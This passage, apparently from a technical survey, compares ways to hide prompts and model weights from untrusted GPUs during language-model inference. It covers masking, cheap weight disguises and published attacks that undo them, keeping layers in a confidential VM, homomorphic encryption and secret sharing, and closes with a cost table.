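The same trick could in principle hide weights. The processor would add a random matrix *R* to *W*, give the GPU the sum, and subtract *xR* from the GPU's result. In the small example, if *R* has the rows (5, 2) and (7, 4), the GPU stores *W* + *R*, with the rows (7, 3) and (7, 7), and returns (1, 0) for *x* = (3, 5). The processor subtracts *xR*, which is (6, 4), and gets (6, 7), as before.

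The result is correct, but calculating *xR* took four multiplications, as many as calculating *xW* would have taken. The processor can't calculate *xR* in advance because it doesn't know *x* until the request arrives. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) call such a mask secure but self-defeating in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*.

Cryptographers have looked for matrices that seem random to everyone except their maker, who can multiply by them quickly. *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (2025) is part of this research. MOSAIC, a system released in July 2026, hides activations and weights, and relies on two standard hardness assumptions. According to Merbaum and colleagues, it ran Qwen2.5-72B with three untrusted GPUs, and its trusted side took 43 milliseconds per token. It generated tokens 10 to 12 times more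 slowly than Maverick, although that comparison leaves out the time Maverick takes to prepare its masks. MOSAIC also adds noise to the outputs and doesn't check the GPUs' results. It still comes closest to what a company protecting a proprietary model needs, provided the trusted side has no trojans.

### Disguising weights cheaply

Most published systems for hiding weights use quicker disguises. Zhou and colleagues reduce the core of seven such systems to four operations:

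- Permuting the columns of the weight matrix.
- Multiplying each column by a secret number.
- Changing a small fraction of the entries.
- Adding a low-rank matrix, which is built from only a few columns and rows.

The trusted processor can undo all four with little computation. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, removing a rank-2 mask takes about 16,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the full product.

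The savings come from leaving much of the matrix intact. For example, if the columns are (2, 0) and (1, 3), doubling the second and swapping them gives the GPU (2, 6) and (2, 0), but (2, 6) still points in the same direction as (1, 3). Many proprietary models start from a public model, and further training changes their columns only slightly. An attacker can therefore undo the permutation by matching each disguised column to the public column closest in direction.

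*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes how researchers used this method, called ArrowMatch, against several systems in 2025. The same researchers proposed a defense, ArrowCloak, which defeats ArrowMatch by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column, changing the columns' directions. They argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that much modern encryption relies on.

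Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof has to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but the ArrowCloak paper only rewrites its equation to look like that problem. Liu and colleagues also broke the scheme in practice. Every column contains the same secret vector, so a standard matrix calculation can find the vector's direction and remove it, after which the columns match the public model again. The attack needed no queries to the protected model and matched at least 99.92% of the columns in six tests. On three classification tasks, the rebuilt models gave the same answer as the originals for 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

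Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but requires more computation. On BERT-base, whose layers are 768 wide, agreement with the original fell from 95.5% with 64 vectors to 48% with 512. The task had two possible answers, so 48% is about what guessing would achieve. But for a 768-wide square matrix, removing 512 vectors takes about a third more multiplications than computing *xW* directly, so the processor would do less work by running the layer itself.

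Zhou and colleagues attacked all four operations together. Many systems change the disguise every few rounds so that an attacker can't study one version for long. Their attack, Collapse, exploits these changes by comparing four versions of the same weights to separate the changing masks from what stays the same. It then uses the public model and at most 1% of the original training data to fill in the rest. Across ten combinations of model and task, copies stolen from five published schemes averaged about 90% accuracy. An attacker with the undisguised weights would have reached 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same training data 62.5%.

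The paper proposes a defence that mixes several columns together, and several rows together. Against this defence, the Collapse attack did no better on average than starting from the public model. But the paper tests the defence only against Collapse, not against an attack adapted to it. ArrowCloak had also passed this kind of test by defeating the attack it was designed to stop. The paper doesn't claim that the new defence is secure in general.

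Unlike these attacks, the one by Saini and colleagues doesn't need a public starting model, so it could also work against models trained from scratch. They attacked a design that hides the order of the weights and uses masks to keep the GPU from learning that order. Because the design reused stored masks, they recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3 8B in about six minutes. At that pace, all 32 layers would take just over three hours. They report that the attack also scales to models with 405 billion parameters. Using new masks each time would stop it, but the processor would again have to do the full multiplication for each one.

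The disguises can also slow inference. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one ArrowCloak-protected block of BERT-base took 923 milliseconds, of which the GPU's calculations took about 6. Moving data and undoing the disguise took nearly all the rest. The prototype ran Python on the trusted side, so a careful implementation should be faster. *Amulet* (2025) avoids most of the transfers by disguising the nonlinear layers too and leaving them on the GPU. It took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected GPU inference. Zhou and colleagues didn't test it, so their results don't show whether it is secure.

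Most of these studies concern models on customers' own devices, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude confidential GPUs. A trojan removes that distinction because it lets the collector obtain what the owner of an ordinary GPU could see. An assessor should assume that low-overhead disguises delay the collector but do not remove the first condition.

### Keeping some layers in the CVM

A company could also run its most valuable layers in the CVM and send the rest to the GPU. If 4 of 32 equal layers stay in the CVM, a trojan in the GPU can copy seven-eighths of the layer weights without defeating any protection. Saini and colleagues call this approach incomplete protection and note that it leaves the GPU underused.

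The missing layers may not be hard to replace. A thief could take substitutes from a public model of the same family and train them to fit, much as Collapse repairs what it can't recover. Nobody has shown how well this would work against a large model trained from scratch. Keeping layers off the GPU also does little for users, since the GPU still receives unmasked activations. It makes the most sense when those layers are the only secret part of the model, such as a small proprietary addition to a public model.

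### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the client or the CVM encrypts the prompt, the GPU runs the model on the encrypted prompt without the key, and the key holder decrypts the answer. Unlike masking, this doesn't require the GPU to send results back to a trusted processor after every layer.

The ciphertexts are much larger than the data they encrypt. *Cachemir* (2026) uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic, with settings that pack 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext. At full size, the ciphertext consists of two lists of 65,536 values of up to 1,763 bits each. That is about 29 MB, or 440 times the 66 kB that the same numbers would take up at 16 bits each. Repeated multiplication also uses up a ciphertext's capacity for further computation, which the GPU has to restore with a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping. The GPU also has to approximate nonlinear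 functions using additions and multiplications.

Researchers have nevertheless run real language models this way. Cachemir supports text generation with models up to Llama-3-8B on an A100. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports processing a 128-token input through all 32 layers on one H100. Adding GPUs doesn't always increase speed. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system was slower on eight GPUs than on four because the links between them carried only 63 GB/s.

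Merbaum and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption takes orders of magnitude more computation than the original task. In 2018, Tramèr and Boneh estimated that Gazelle, a cryptographic system of the time, had at most a thousandth of the throughput of a trusted processor running the model alone. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than that processor, which implies that it was at least 50,000 times faster than Gazelle. That figure is old and comes from image models, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for Llama. Still, an operator should expect to reserve homomorphic encryption for small jobs where secrecy matters far more than speed.

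The Llama systems encrypt the user's input, but the server normally holds the weights in readable form. A trojan could therefore steal the model even though it couldn't read the prompts. Encrypting the weights as well is possible, but the server would then have to multiply ciphertexts together, which takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number.

### Secret sharing across GPUs

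Secret sharing splits each number into random-looking parts and gives them to different machines. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the additive version, in which the parts add up to the secret. To share *x* = (3, 5) modulo 11, the CVM could send (9, 2) to GPU A and (5, 3) to GPU B. Neither part alone reveals anything about *x*. If both GPUs have *W* and multiply their parts by it, A returns (7, 4) and B returns (10, 3). The sum is (6, 7), which equals *xW*.

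To hide the weights too, the CVM has to share *W* in the same way. The GPUs then need products that combine A's part of *x* with B's part of *W*, which neither can calculate alone. The usual solution is to prepare shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product. The GPUs reveal only *x* − *a* and *w* − *b* to each other, and then use:

*xw* = (*x* − *a*)(*w* − *b*) + (*x* − *a*)*b* + *a*(*w* − *b*) + *ab*

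With *x* = 3, *w* = 2, *a* = 4 and *b* = 5, the GPUs reveal 10 and 8. The four terms are 80, 50, 32 and 20. Their sum is 182, which equals 6 modulo 11, the product of *x* and *w*. Each GPU can calculate its own share of every term, so neither obtains *x* or *w*.

Secret sharing doesn't rely on lightweight obfuscation that an attacker might reverse, but it requires a lot of communication and preparation. The GPUs exchange data for every product of two shared values, and the nonlinear functions need further protocols. *FuseFSS* (2026) tests language models with a 128-token input and one workstation GPU per party, and reports both the traffic and the prepared keys for a single inference in gigabytes. Its security proof allows the parties to learn the sizes of the data.

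Secrecy depends on the two GPUs not colluding. In a trojan attack, they could collude without exchanging messages, because each could write its shares where the same collector would find them. The collector could then recover the data by adding the shares together. As with an external controller, the two chips should therefore come from different makers and, where possible, different foundries.

Using GPUs from different makers doesn't protect the data if both GPUs are attached to one hostile host. Suppose GPU A has a trojan and GPU B has neither a trojan nor a confidential mode. The host gets A's share from the trojan and reads B's share from B's memory. The second GPU therefore needs an effective confidential mode or a separate operator who won't cooperate with the first. A separate operator may be easier to find than a second maker's GPU with a confidential mode that outsiders have tested.

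*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) notes that most work on secure inference assumes passive adversaries, which follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they receive. A trojan that only copies its shares fits that assumption, but one that also alters its messages might not. A customer worried about altered messages needs a protocol designed for active adversaries, which usually has more overhead.

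### What each method hides and costs

The costs come from different machines and baselines, so they don't rank the methods precisely.

| Method | What it hides from the GPU | Measured cost | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time masks, with a trusted processor | Prompts and activations | Less than twice as fast as the processor alone | Qwen3-4B |
| Masks from public ingredients, with a trusted GPU | Prompts and activations | 19 to 27 ms of trusted work per token, plus mask preparation | Qwen2.5-72B |
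| MOSAIC, with a trusted GPU | Prompts, activations and weights | 43 ms of trusted work per token; generates 10 to 12 times more slowly than the row above | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Cheap weight disguises | Weights, until an attacker undoes the disguise | 923 ms for one BERT-base block, including 6 ms of GPU work | Qwen2.5-1.5B for Collapse; 405 billion parameters for the attack on reused masks |
| Some layers in the CVM | Only the weights of those layers | Those layers run at processor speed | No measurement in these studies |
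| Homomorphic encryption | Prompts and activations; usually not weights | Orders of magnitude more computation | Llama-3-8B |
| Secret sharing between two GPUs | Prompts and activations, and weights if shared, unless one attacker gets both sets of shares | Traffic and keys reported in gigabytes per 128-token inference | Tests used one workstation GPU per party |
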